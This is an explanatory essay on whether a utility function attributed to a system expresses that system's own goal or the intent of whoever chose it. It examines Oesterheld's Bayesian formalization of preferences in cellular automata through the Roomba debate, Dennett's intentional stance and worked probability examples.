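# Whether a utility function states the goal of a system or the intentions of whoever chose it

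## What does it mean to say that a physical system has a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone or something prefers. Economists use these functions to describe people choosing between options. Philosophers and AI researchers also attribute them to thermostats, animals and robots, which can mean either that the system itself has the goal the function describes or that someone with that goal chose the system. People easily confuse these two meanings because the goal of a well-made system usually matches the goal of whoever chose it.

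In 2009, two commenters on the discussion forum LessWrong argued about whether a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has the goal of cleaning floors. One of them, commenting under the post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, said it does, because its designers wanted it to clean floors and it does so. The other, who owned a Roomba, replied that the designers have that intention and the robot does not. The owner was willing to credit the robot with the purpose of eliminating heavy dirt, because a sensor in its dust intake detects unusually heavy dirt and the robot works over that patch until it is no longer filthy. But the robot could not detect whether the whole room was clean, and it stopped only when its battery ran down or somebody switched it off. In the owner's view, a model with a finer dust detector that ran until the whole floor was clean would have had the larger purpose.

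On the *system reading*, an attributed utility function is the goal of the object itself. On the *chooser reading*, it was the goal of an entity that chose the object from the alternatives. This chooser may be a designer, a buyer, a user or a process such as natural selection, and it may be purely hypothetical. The Roomba's owner thought the robot's goal was heavy dirt and the people's goal was clean rooms. The other commenter thought the two goals were the same. When pressed, that commenter allowed that a machine's purpose can be distinguished from what its makers intended, but insisted that the two are linked, since designers try to give the machine the purpose they have in mind. That is a fair remark about good design, but it leaves open what to say when the attempt only half succeeds, as the owner thought it had here.

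Many people naturally read a program's utility function as stating the intentions of whoever chose it. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) describes an "old reflex", the view that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. He thinks this reflex is right for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, because when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

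### Utility functions over histories

The owner also challenged the other commenter to write down the Roomba's utility function. The commenter replied that one could rank the robot's possible motor outputs at each moment, placing the output it actually produces highest. The owner objected that this method gives anything a utility function, since one can assign 1 to the action the thing takes and 0 to every other.

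A more informative function would assign numbers to states of the world outside the robot. But many goals concern how long something lasts or in what order things happen, which a single state can't capture. Oesterheld (2018) therefore assigns utilities to entire histories in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, an attempt to define the preferences of physical objects mathematically. A *history* is the complete sequence of states that a world passes through.

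Over a week, a robot might leave a room dirty, clean it once, or clean it every day. A utility function that expresses what the designers wanted might assign these three histories 0, 1 and 3. A function that expresses only the elimination of heavy dirt would instead assign equal numbers to two histories that differ only in fine dust. The disagreement about the Roomba is partly about which of these functions to write down, and partly about whose function it is once someone has written it.

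The numbers carry less information than they seem to. Levine states the classical result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over the outcomes. Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle.
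- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

Then there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and *u* is unique up to replacement by *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

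With the values 0, 1 and 3, an even chance between the dirty week and the week of daily cleaning has an expected utility of 1.5, so it ranks above the certainty of one cleaning, at 1. Doubling every value and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 11, and the gamble still ranks higher, at 8 against 7. Other changes can alter the preferences even when they keep the histories in the same order. If the third of the original values drops from 3 to 1.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75 and ranks below the single cleaning.

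A utility function has no natural zero or unit. Oesterheld points out that *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but 2*u* counts for twice as much when one adds up different individuals' utilities, as his moral theory requires. He sets aside this difficulty, which doesn't affect what the goal is or whose goal it is.

The theorem starts with an agent that already has preferences between lotteries. This matters because someone watching a Roomba sees only its movements across the carpet, not a ranking of lotteries.

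### Agents outside their world, and agents in it

Most of decision theory and game theory takes the agent for granted in the same way. In the standard agent-environment model (Levine sets out one version), the world is at each step in a state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation, which may be noisy, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events, and the agent follows whatever policy has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. The modeller decides what counts as the agent and supplies its utility function before the first step.

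Oesterheld calls this picture dualist. Its agents are not part of the physical world, physical laws cannot influence their thoughts, and what they want does not depend on how they are built. He finds these assumptions natural enough in game theory, where the players are outside the game and do not decide what goals to pursue. But the assumptions fail for brains, which obey the same physical laws as everything else, and for a Roomba, whose response to dirt changes if somebody drops it down the stairs.

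Once a model treats agents as made of the same matter as their surroundings, it can no longer simply stipulate which objects are agents or what utility function a given object has. Even the agent's boundary is hard to choose. It could enclose just a cleaning robot, the robot and its charging dock, or also the person who empties the dust bin. Biehl and Virgo (2022) encounter the same problem in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They propose a test of whether a given physical system counts as a rational agent, but note that a general answer may first require an account of how to obtain a candidate system from a causally closed universe, meaning one with no outside intervention.

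### A world without labels

Oesterheld addresses these questions directly by replacing real physics with a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells whose states change in discrete time steps. He writes the world as a triple (*C*, *S*, *d*), where *C* is a countable set of cells, *S* is the finite set of states a cell can be in, and *d* is the update rule, which maps each complete assignment of states to the one at the next time step. His definition is broader than the usual textbook one, because his cells need not lie on a grid and a cell's next state need not depend only on its neighbours.

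A *structure* is an assignment of states to a finite set of cells, and it represents a physical object. A history *h* is the sequence of states produced by applying the rule *d* repeatedly to an initial state *s*, so *h*(0) = *s* and *h*(*n*) = *d*(*h*(*n* − 1)).

A small example shows how little an observer can infer from this. Six cells form a ring, and each is either 0 or 1. A cell is 1 at the next step exactly when one of its two neighbours is 1 and the other is 0. If the ring is 001000 at step 0, it becomes 010100 at step 1 and 100010 at step 2, then alternates between those last two states forever. At step 1, the second, third and fourth cells form the structure 101, whose middle cell stays 0 at every later step. One observer might say that the structure protects the 0 at its centre. Another might say that it drives 1s away from the centre, since the two 1s are twice as far from it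 at the next step. A third might object that the rule produces all of this behaviour and the structure does nothing.

This description of the world is complete, yet it does not contain the words "agent" or "goal". The six cells have 63 non-empty subsets, so each time step contains 63 structures that are candidates for agents, though nobody would think of most of them as objects. Oesterheld uses a frame from Conway's Game of Life, a well-known two-dimensional automaton, as his illustration and comments that it is very unclear what the agents are and which preferences they have. He mentions that some writers have proposed cellular automata as models of our universe, but he does not rely on their being right. Others have since built agents into their worlds in a similar way. For example, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the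 environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

If a physical world contains no goals, we can still ask what an observer gains by speaking of them. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, answered with the example of someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

The player could take the *physical stance* and predict the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables, so people use the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the *design stance*, the player would ignore the physics and follow the program, assuming that each part performs its function. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their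 designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, in which the player treats the computer as having information about the board and the goal of winning, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it. The prediction fails if the program plays badly, but it may be the only one anybody can make.

For Dennett, the choice between the stances is pragmatic. The same person can treat the machine as an opponent one evening and as something to repair the next morning without contradiction. His definition says only that ascribing beliefs and desires to such systems explains and predicts what they do, not that they "really" have them.

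In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) express part of this mathematically. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else designed, for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist looks for every goal that the robot's behaviour is consistent with pursuing. They stress that a mechanistic description of the robot and a description by goals and beliefs are two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. They stay neutral on the old dispute over whether a "true" agent needs something more. They cite Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence as counting even simple feedback systems as agents, and the philosophers Dretske and Jonas as denying that a thermostat is one.

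Dennett's intentional stance seems to support the view that a utility function states the system's own goal. A chess player can ascribe the goal of winning to a computer regardless of what its programmer intended. But Dennett recommends the stance only where there is reason to expect good design. His example is a distant planet whose inhabitants look nothing like us, where knowing that natural selection had been at work would justify ascribing beliefs and desires to them. That justification depends on how the creatures came to be as they are, so selection has a role even in an ascription that appears to be about the creatures alone.

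### From the object back to a goal

Dennett's player starts with a goal and works forward to a move. Attributing a utility function to an unfamiliar object means going backwards, from the object to a goal, and the standard tool for backward inference is Bayes' theorem. It says how probable a hypothesis is once a piece of evidence has come in:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

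Suppose someone finds a pair of left-handed scissors in an office drawer and wants to know whether a left-handed person bought them. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 people who buy scissors are left-handed. The *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, is then 10 per cent. If 60 of those 100 buy left-handed scissors, and 18 of the 900 right-handers also do, perhaps as gifts, the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds, is 60 per cent for a left-handed buyer and 2 per cent for a right-handed one. Of the 78 people who buy left-handed scissors, 60 are left-handed, so the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, is 60/78, or about 77 per cent.

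Oesterheld describes his method as reversing the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem. The evidence is that a certain structure exists at a certain time step, and the hypothesis is a utility function, so that the result is the probability of the utility function given the structure. With the scissors it is obvious what the hypothesis is about, namely a buyer, who was left-handed or right-handed before the scissors came into it. With a structure in a cellular automaton it is not obvious at all. Oesterheld begins by calling the utility function a hypothesis about the structure's "true intentions", and at once concedes that in a purely physical world there is nothing but the structure, so that such intentions do not really exist. His solution is to equate intention with purpose. He lists two interpretations of *u* as a hypothesis that explains the structure *str*:

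- The structure itself has the goal: *u* "is the goal of structure str".
- Something else had it: to maximize *u* "was the goal of an entity that chose str".

Oesterheld equates these two readings, the system reading and the chooser reading. He finds the chooser reading more useful for the calculation because it describes a process that could have generated the data. But the system reading attributes a present goal to the system, while the chooser reading attributes a past goal to whoever chose it. In the ring of six cells, nobody chose 101. An initial state and an update rule produced it, so the entity that "chose" it can only be "hypothetical", as Oesterheld himself puts it.

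## How can Bayes' theorem assign a utility function to a physical structure?

Suppose a biologist finds a very odd organism and wants to know what it is trying to do. Oesterheld suggests putting it into different surroundings and seeing what it does to them. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, the organism seems to want more of it. But some quantities, such as entropy (roughly, the disorder of a system), rise with or without the organism, so people do not usually say that the organism wants more of them. Some utility functions also seem unlikely from the start because they are very complex or specific.

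Oesterheld tries to capture all three intuitions with Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | *str*@*i*) = P(*str*@*i* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*str*@*i*)

Here *u* is a utility function over histories, and *str*@*i* is the event that the structure *str* exists at time step *i*. The posterior on the left represents how important *u* is to the structure. Oesterheld finds this quantity very hard to grasp intuitively. He thinks the terms on the right are clearer, though nobody can measure them the way we measure how often a die lands on six. He calls P(*u*) and P(*str*@*i*) ultimately subjective.

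### Why the evidence includes a time step

In the ring of six cells described earlier, the second, third and fourth cells form the structure 101 at step 1, 000 at step 2, and 101 again at step 3 and every later odd step. If the evidence were only that 101 occupies these cells, the structure at step 1 and its double at step 3 would have the same posterior for every utility function. Any goal the structure at step 1 had about its own fate, such as personal happiness (Oesterheld's example), would then also have to apply to the fate of all its later doubles. If the evidence also includes the time step, the two structures can have different utility functions.

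Another solution he considers is to apply a utility function only to the part of the history that begins when the structure comes into existence. All the doubles could then share one function and apply it to different stretches of time. He doesn't adopt this solution, because it neglects cases in which the past depends on what an agent does now. His example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

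### The likelihood: how well the structure serves the goal

The likelihood P(*str*@*i* | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational agent that wants to maximize *u* would choose *str* at step *i*. The better a structure maximizes *u*, the higher this probability is. Oesterheld expects good choices from the agent that picks the structure, whereas Dennett's chess player expects them from the computer itself.

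It matters that the chooser is only approximately rational. A perfectly rational chooser with full information would always take the best structure available, so any structure that fell even slightly short would have a likelihood of zero. If a better thermostat were possible, a thermostat that lets the room drift by half a degree would then be no evidence of a goal about temperature. With an approximately rational chooser, the imperfect thermostat keeps a reasonable likelihood.

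For any one utility function, the likelihoods of all the structures that could occupy the same cells at the same step must add up to 1. The formula accounts for entropy in this way, because if many structures serve a goal equally well, each has only a small likelihood.

### The prior: how plausible the goal is in itself

Oesterheld says the prior P(*u*) should express the "intrinsic plausibility" of a goal. He doesn't mean moral plausibility and doesn't want to exclude evil or banal goals. Since utility functions serve here as hypotheses that explain a structure, he suggests Solomonoff's formalization of Occam's razor, which is often recommended as a prior for hypotheses in general. Under this prior, a utility function is less probable the longer its shortest description in some programming language. In the usual version, each additional binary digit halves the probability, so a function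 whose shortest description has *K* binary digits gets a weight of about 2^(−*K*).

Without a prior like this, we could not choose between the many utility functions that a structure serves equally well. McGregor and colleagues can leave the choice open because they look for every goal that fits the behaviour. Oesterheld wants to add up the preferences of different structures, so he needs a weight for each function.

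Solomonoff's prior also ensures that at most countably many utility functions have nonzero probability. This matters because there are uncountably many utility functions over histories, and a sum over all of them can converge only if at most countably many terms are nonzero. The prior gives zero probability to any function that no program can compute, and there are only countably many programs.

### Where indifferent structures go

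If the utility functions are competing hypotheses, the denominator is the total probability of the structure under all of them:

P(*str*@*i*) = Σ*ᵤ* P(*str*@*i* | *u*) × P(*u*)

The posteriors for any one structure then add up to 1. Oesterheld admits that this is not how we normally think about preferences. Some things seem to have several goals and others none, just as a patient can have two diseases at once or be healthy. One could instead estimate, separately for each utility function, the probability that the structure has it. These probabilities might add up to nearly zero for a pebble and well above 1 for a person.

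He nevertheless treats the functions as competitors, so their probabilities must sum to 1 even for a pebble. He gives most of that total to constant utility functions, which assign the same number to every history and which he calls "don't care" functions. A chooser with such a function has no reason to prefer one structure to another, and if it picks at random, the function's likelihood is the same for every structure. Constant functions also have a high prior because their descriptions are very short. A structure that is not especially good for anything should therefore end up with one of them, and Oesterheld concludes that an equal total for every structure doesn't imply equal moral standing.

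### An illustration with eight structures

The numbers in this example are invented. A few cells can hold any one of eight structures, and an observer finds one of them. The example uses only four candidate utility functions to keep the calculation short, and their descriptions take 1, 3, 4 and 10 binary digits.

| Utility function | Prior before normalizing | Normalized prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
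|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 72.6% | 1/8 | 49.7% |
| A goal that all eight structures meet | 1/8 | 18.2% | 1/8 | 12.4% |
| A goal that only the observed structure meets | 1/16 | 9.1% | 3/4 | 37.3% |
| A function tailored to the observed structure | 1/1024 | 0.1% | 3/4 | 0.6% |

The four priors in the second column add up to about 0.69, so dividing each by that total gives the normalized priors. The average probability of the observed structure under the four functions, weighted by these normalized priors, is about 18.3 per cent. A function becomes more probable after the observation if its likelihood is higher than this average, and less probable if it is lower.

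The probability of the constant function falls from 72.6 to 49.7 per cent, because an indifferent chooser would pick this structure only one time in eight. It is still the most probable of the four functions, because its prior probability was much higher than the others' and one structure out of eight is fairly weak evidence of a goal.

The probability of the goal that all eight structures meet falls by the same proportion, from 18.2 to 12.4 per cent. The observed structure meets this goal, but so would any other, as with the organism that increases entropy. The observation is equally likely whether the chooser has this goal or is indifferent, so the constant function remains four times as probable.

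The probability of the goal that only the observed structure meets rises from 9.1 to 37.3 per cent, because a chooser with this goal would pick that structure three times out of four. In this case, the structure's success in meeting the goal is evidence that the chooser had it.

The tailored function might assign value only to the presence of this exact arrangement in these exact cells. It fits the evidence as well as the simpler goal in the row above, so its probability also roughly quadruples. But it started out 64 times less probable than that goal, and it remains so after the observation.

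The result is quite different if the observer finds one of the other seven structures. If these seven equally share the remaining quarter of the probability under each of the last two functions, each gets 1/28. The constant function then rises to 77.7 per cent, the goal that all eight meet rises to 19.4 per cent, the distinctive goal falls to 2.8 per cent and the tailored function falls almost to zero. An unremarkable structure thus counts as mostly indifferent, as Oesterheld intends, though more than a fifth of the probability still goes to functions that are not constant.

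### When a tailored function wins

The prior doesn't always make tailored functions improbable. Suppose a structure has *n* cells with two possible states each. An indifferent chooser picks any particular one of the 2^*n* arrangements with probability 2^(−*n*). A function that values exactly one irregular arrangement has to specify the state of every cell, which takes about *n* binary digits and lowers its prior by the same factor. In the example above, the tailored function is about 85 times less probable than the constant one. Because the two effects cancel, it would stay 85 times less probable if the structure had a thousand cells and the fixed penalties were the same.

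The two effects no longer cancel when the arrangement is regular. Suppose a row of twenty cells is all 0, and twelve binary digits are enough to describe a function that values these cells being 0. If the other assumptions stay the same, this function is 384 times as probable as the constant one, so a blank patch of the world would almost certainly have the goal of being blank.

This result depends on an indifferent chooser picking all arrangements equally often. If it picked simple arrangements more often, a blank row would be less surprising and the advantage would shrink or vanish. Oesterheld doesn't specify how often an indifferent chooser picks each arrangement, so his formula is compatible with either assumption.

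### From goals to welfare

Oesterheld wants to know what structures prefer because he wants to formalize preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. He defines the welfare of a structure in a history *h* as

*U*(*str*@*i*) = Σ*ᵤ* P(*u* | *str*@*i*) × *u*(*h*)

In the example, let the constant function assign 0 to every history, and let each of the other functions assign 1 to histories in which its goal succeeds and 0 to the rest. If all three goals succeed, the observed structure has a welfare of about 0.50. If a later event makes its distinctive goal fail, its welfare drops to 0.13. For any of the seven other structures, whether that goal succeeds changes welfare by only 0.03.

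Using the probabilities as weights blurs the difference between being unsure which goal a system has and being sure that it has several. For example, the formula could give equal weight to food and company whether we are unsure which one a dog wants or sure that it wants both. Oesterheld accepts the name "expected utility" for the result but denies that there is an actual utility for us to be uncertain about.

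The last step is to add up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

Σ*ᵢ* Σ*_str@i* *U*(*str*@*i*)

The better history is the one with the higher total. Most formal versions of utilitarianism also add up welfare, but they begin with a list of agents, whereas Oesterheld's sum covers every finite set of cells. He therefore doesn't have to say which structures are alive, conscious or persons, which he thinks are very difficult to define as yes-or-no properties of a physical system. He relies on the constant functions to keep irrelevant structures from affecting the comparison.

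The number of structures in such a world is fixed. The six-cell ring always has 63, so creating an agent replaces some mostly indifferent structures with others that have definite goals. Whether this improves the world depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If goals count 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, a being whose every goal fails adds nothing to the total, and creating it does no harm. If they count 0 when they succeed and −1 when they fail, creating the same being makes the world worse, but creating a satisfied one doesn't make it better. Oesterheld's formula works with either scale. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, is sure that creating an unfulfilled preference is bad but unsure whether creating a fulfilled one is good.

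Even the constant functions are harmless only if the constant is 0. If it were 5, the observed structure in the example would receive about 2.5 points from its constant function, and any of the other seven would receive about 3.9. A history would therefore score higher on this count for containing structures that are more likely to have a constant function, which expresses no preference.

Oesterheld's paper first appeared online in the journal *Synthese* in September 2015. His 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, proposed a variant in which welfare depends on how far an agent believes that its preferences are fulfilled. It keeps the posterior over utility functions but replaces *u*(*h*) with the expected value of *u* given the agent's physical state. His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books,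 talked to experts and visited the Arctic, and her brain encodes what she learned. If that evidence is discouraging, she counts as unhappy under the new formula, even if the environment is doing well. The original formula would depend only on the actual state of the environment.

In the preprint, Oesterheld thinks that the earlier method's assumption of rationality works well enough for preferences that it is not immediately refuted, but that it seems to fail for beliefs. A brain may encode facts that its owner could never work out, and people also misuse what they know. He imagines a driver, Bob, whose own information implies a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a crash next year, but who puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent and is happier than the formula implies. Oesterheld suggests that it might be better to ignore the irrelevant physical details of an organism and consider only the algorithm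 it implements, perhaps for preferences as well, though he notes that it is difficult to say which algorithm a physical system implements.

### Sums that may have no value

The total may not exist. Histories go on forever, and a world can have infinitely many cells, so the series can diverge. Even when it converges, its value can depend on the order of the terms, and cells and utility functions, unlike time steps, have no natural order. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69 in that order, but taking two negative terms after each positive one halves the total. Riemann proved that reordering a series of this kind can give it any value.

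Oesterheld replies that we may still be able to compare two histories by adding up the differences in their welfare at each step. If the structures in one history have a total welfare of 2 at every step and those in another have 1, both totals are infinite, but the first history is ahead by 1 at each step and is clearly better. If the lead keeps switching, this method may give no answer, and he would then call the two histories incomparable or about equally good. The reply is reasonable, but he acknowledges that it doesn't remove the problem of order.

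The sum over utility functions creates another difficulty. "Multiply by 10^100" takes very few symbols to write, so Solomonoff's prior lowers the probability of the multiplied function by far less than the multiplication raises its values. The multiplied version of a goal then contributes more to a structure's welfare than the original does, and a larger multiple contributes even more. Oesterheld mentions in a footnote that one could restrict utilities to the interval from 0 to 1, which would avoid infinite utilities and allow normalization. But Tomasik points out that normalization also has odd results. He imagines an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. On a normalized scale, the extra cookie matters as much to this agent as the difference between a fulfilling life and many days of torture followed by death matters to someone else.

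### Trivial agents

Oesterheld also worries that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate the comparison of histories. The eight-structure example shows how this could happen. An ordinary structure is hardly evidence of any goal, so its posterior stays close to the prior. For each of the seven ordinary structures, the posterior gives 19.4 per cent of the weight to the goal that all eight meet. In a world with one remarkable structure and a thousand ordinary ones, the remarkable structure's distinctive goal would have a weight of about 0.4 from that structure and 28 from the others. The goal that every structure meets would have a weight of about 194. If that goal were the increase of entropy, the comparison of histories would depend mostly on entropy, although no structure has done anything special to increase it. To avoid this, the prior would have to give constant functions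 nearly all the weight, and any other goal would then need much stronger evidence.

Tomasik has a similar worry about very small physical processes, which might behave somewhat like thermostats and outweigh everything else because there are so many of them. He would give a thermostat's preference an extremely small weight, and thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He finds it plausible that animals have more moral weight because they are more complex. Oesterheld's formula gives no extra weight for complexity, because each structure's weights add up to 1, whether it is a mouse or a single cell.

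On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a similar calculation for deciding which computation a physical system implements. He pretends that a random computation produced the system, together with a scheme for translating physical states into computational ones, and he applies Bayes' theorem with a prior that falls as 2^(−*K*). The two calculations were not developed independently. Oesterheld credits Tomasik's comments with prompting him to systematize his formalization, and Tomasik acknowledges that early drafts of Oesterheld's paper may have inspired some of his proposals.

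Tomasik sees a problem with giving too much weight to either simplicity or accuracy. Too much weight on simplicity favors trivial computations. Any physical process implements a machine that merely passes from one state to another, since one can call everything before a certain moment the first state and everything after it the second. He thinks such computations may have too little moral value to matter, but he also takes seriously the possibility that they dominate. With too much weight on accuracy, the best explanation of the system may be the laws of physics themselves, which would describe it correctly but not reveal any agent.

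The essayist niplav (2023) raises a related objection to preference utilitarianism. If possible beings count, a strong optimizer would look for whatever has the greatest preference for existing, which might be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. Oesterheld's sum includes every structure that ever comes into existence, so it seems open to the same objection, though niplav doesn't discuss Oesterheld.

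### What the formula leaves unspecified

Nobody can settle these worries by running the calculation, because Oesterheld's formula is incomputable. One reason is that no program can compute Solomonoff's prior in general, which is already a problem for the six-cell ring. Applying the formula to the real world would also require translating it into our laws of physics and having complete information about every particle. Oesterheld says this makes the theory hard to judge even as a moral ideal, since it may differ from our intuitions in ways we cannot detect. He is prepared to see it revised or discarded.

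He also says that both the likelihood and the prior need a more formal definition. Specifying the likelihood seems to require settling what a rational agent should choose, and decision theorists disagree about that. The prior depends on the programming language used to describe the utility functions. If the constant function in the eight-structure example took three bits to describe instead of one, its posterior would fall from 49.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of the distinctive goal would rise from 37.3 to 59.4 per cent. Two observers using different languages could therefore agree about the state of every cell but disagree about whether the structure probably has a goal.

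## Why does the calculation refer to an entity that chose the structure?

The scissors in the office drawer had a buyer, but a structure in a cellular automaton usually has nobody behind it. Oesterheld nevertheless includes an entity that chose the structure. His argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The evidence is that the structure *str* exists at time step *i*.
2. Bayes' theorem needs the probability of this evidence under each utility function *u*.
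3. "The structure has the goal *u*" describes the structure once it exists, but it describes no process that would produce this structure rather than another.
4. "Something that wanted to maximize *u* chose the structure" does describe such a process, because a chooser with that goal tends to pick structures that serve it.

If we assume a left-handed person bought the scissors, we can estimate how likely they were to end up in the drawer, because we know how often left-handers buy such scissors. Knowing only that the scissors suit a left-handed person isn't enough to estimate this.

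The calculation refers to an entity that chose the structure because we can estimate how well a structure serves *u* without knowing whether it has the goal *u*. We can find some conditional probabilities by counting instead. A doctor can count how many patients with flu have a fever, without knowing how the virus causes it, because there is a separate test for flu. In principle, we could also collect all the structures that have the goal *u* and count how many are like this one. But to collect them, we would already need to know how to tell which goal a structure has, which is what we are using the calculation to find out.

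Oesterheld claims only a practical advantage for the chooser reading. He calls it "more useful" because it comes closer to typical statistical models. In his 2018 preprint on hedonic well-being, he restates the formula without a chooser. The posterior is then the probability that the agent's own goal is to maximize *u*, and the likelihood measures how suitable the agent is for maximizing it. But suitability is not itself a probability. A heater that keeps a room warm twice as well as another isn't necessarily twice as likely to exist. To get a likelihood, we must specify how strongly suitability affects which structure we find, and assuming a chooser with a known degree of reliability is one way to do that.

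### An imaginary process

Statisticians usually hope that the process in their model resembles one that took place. Somebody did buy the scissors, for example. But in the ring of six cells, the initial state and the update rule produced the structure 101. Given both, the probability of 101 at step 1 is 1, and the explanation doesn't involve a goal.

The chooser reading is therefore literally false of this structure. If the calculation gives some goal a posterior of 90 per cent, this can only mean that a chooser, had there been one, would probably have had that goal. It is reasonable to want to know this, but it is a claim about an imaginary chooser. To reach a claim about the structure, we need Oesterheld's further step of equating intention with purpose, and the resemblance to a statistical model does not support that step.

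### When the evidence is behaviour

The argument also depends on treating the existence of the structure as the evidence, as Oesterheld does. Suppose we instead take the Roomba as given and record whether it stays at each dirty patch or moves on. If it pursues heavy dirt, it stays 90 per cent of the time, and if it is indifferent, it stays half the time. If we start with a probability of 10 per cent that it pursues heavy dirt and then see it stay at six patches in a row, the probability rises to 79 per cent.

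This calculation uses Bayes' theorem in the same way, but it includes no designer or buyer. The data are now the robot's movements, which the robot itself produces, so "This robot pursues heavy dirt" describes a process that generates the data. Orseau and colleagues used a method of this kind in 2018 to calculate the probability that a system is well described as an agent rather than a device, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024).

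In the Roomba example, the robot selects its movements, while in Oesterheld's formula, the chooser selects the robot. The statistical form fits both cases, so it can't show whether the utility function belongs to the system or to its chooser.

Oesterheld does have a reason to prefer the structure at a single moment to behaviour as evidence. To describe behaviour, we must be able to follow one body through time and distinguish what it does from what happens to it. McGregor and colleagues begin by specifying their system's possible inputs and outputs, but a bare cellular automaton has neither. The second, third and fourth cells of the ring hold 101 at one step and 000 at the next, and the update rule doesn't determine whether one body changed or another replaced it.

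Still, his initial intuition, the experiment with the odd organism, was about behaviour. He adds in a footnote that we could instead ask the organism what it would do, or infer its typical behaviour from its internal parts. All of these methods would tell us about the organism, and the chooser comes in only when he turns the intuition into a formula.

### Pebbles and avalanches

A likelihood that refers to a chooser has no definite value until we say what the chooser is like. Suppose a box holds 1,000 pebbles, and exactly one has the right shape and weight to start an avalanche on a certain slope. Somebody takes a pebble from the box, rolls it down the slope, and starts an avalanche. Beforehand, we thought there was a 1 per cent chance that this person wanted an avalanche and a 99 per cent chance that they didn't care which pebble they took.

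An indifferent person picks this pebble one time in 1,000. If a person who wants the avalanche knows which pebble will work and picks it 90 per cent of the time, the posterior for wanting it is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.009 / 0.00999,

or about 90 per cent. If that person doesn't know which pebble will work, the chance of picking it is one in 1,000 under both hypotheses, and the posterior stays at 1 per cent. Other assumptions give other results:

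| What a person who wants the avalanche is like | Chance of picking this pebble | Posterior for wanting the avalanche |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which pebble works and picks it 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Knows which pebble works but picks it only half the time | 50% | 83% |
| Knows only that it is one of 100 grey pebbles and picks one of those at random | 1% | 9% |
| Has no idea which pebble works | 0.1% | 1% |
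| Wrongly thinks another pebble works and picks that one 90% of the time | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The options matter too. If the box had held only ten pebbles, including the one that works, an indifferent person would have picked it one time in ten. The posterior probability that the person wanted the avalanche would then be only about 8 per cent, even if they were well informed and reliable.

If the chooser were a real person, we could answer these questions by counting the pebbles or finding out whether the person had studied the slope. Since the chooser is hypothetical, we have to stipulate the answers. Oesterheld concedes that the likelihood depends on what exactly the hypothesis *u* is supposed to express. But he seems to have in mind a chooser who knows what will work, since he gives better structures higher likelihoods.

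With such a chooser, the posterior probability that the pebble has the goal of starting an avalanche is 90 per cent. This makes sense as a statement about the person who took the pebble from the box, but little sense as one about the pebble itself, which has the same shape and weight in every row of the table. Oesterheld could reply that a goal about one avalanche on one slope takes many symbols to describe, so its prior should be far below 1 per cent. That would deal with contrived goals, but a pebble could just as easily happen to serve a simple one.

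Philosophers have had a similar dispute over the biological design argument, which infers a designer from the features of living things. Sober reconstructed the argument in terms of likelihoods and held that it is intrinsically defective, partly because he restricts the extra assumptions one may bring in. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (Boudry and Leuridan, 2011) objects that this restriction would also rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning, and argues that the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence. The objection seems right for the pebble, since we often assume without checking that people know what they are doing. But no evidence can count against assumptions about a chooser that everyone agrees is imaginary, as it can against assumptions about a biological designer, who either existed or did not.

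### A creature on a chain

The pebble serves a goal that it doesn't seem to have, but a creature can also have a goal that it cannot serve. Suppose 1,000 structures could occupy a place near a pond. One is a thirsty animal that will walk to the water, and another is the same animal on a chain too short to reach it. The prior is again 1 per cent for the goal that the animal drinks and 99 per cent for indifference. A chooser who wants the animal to drink picks the free animal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 999 structures.

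The two animals have the same brain and the same thirst, yet the posterior for this goal rises to 90 per cent if we find the free animal and falls to 0.1 per cent if we find the chained one. It falls because somebody who wanted the animal to drink is unlikely to have chosen an arrangement in which it can't.

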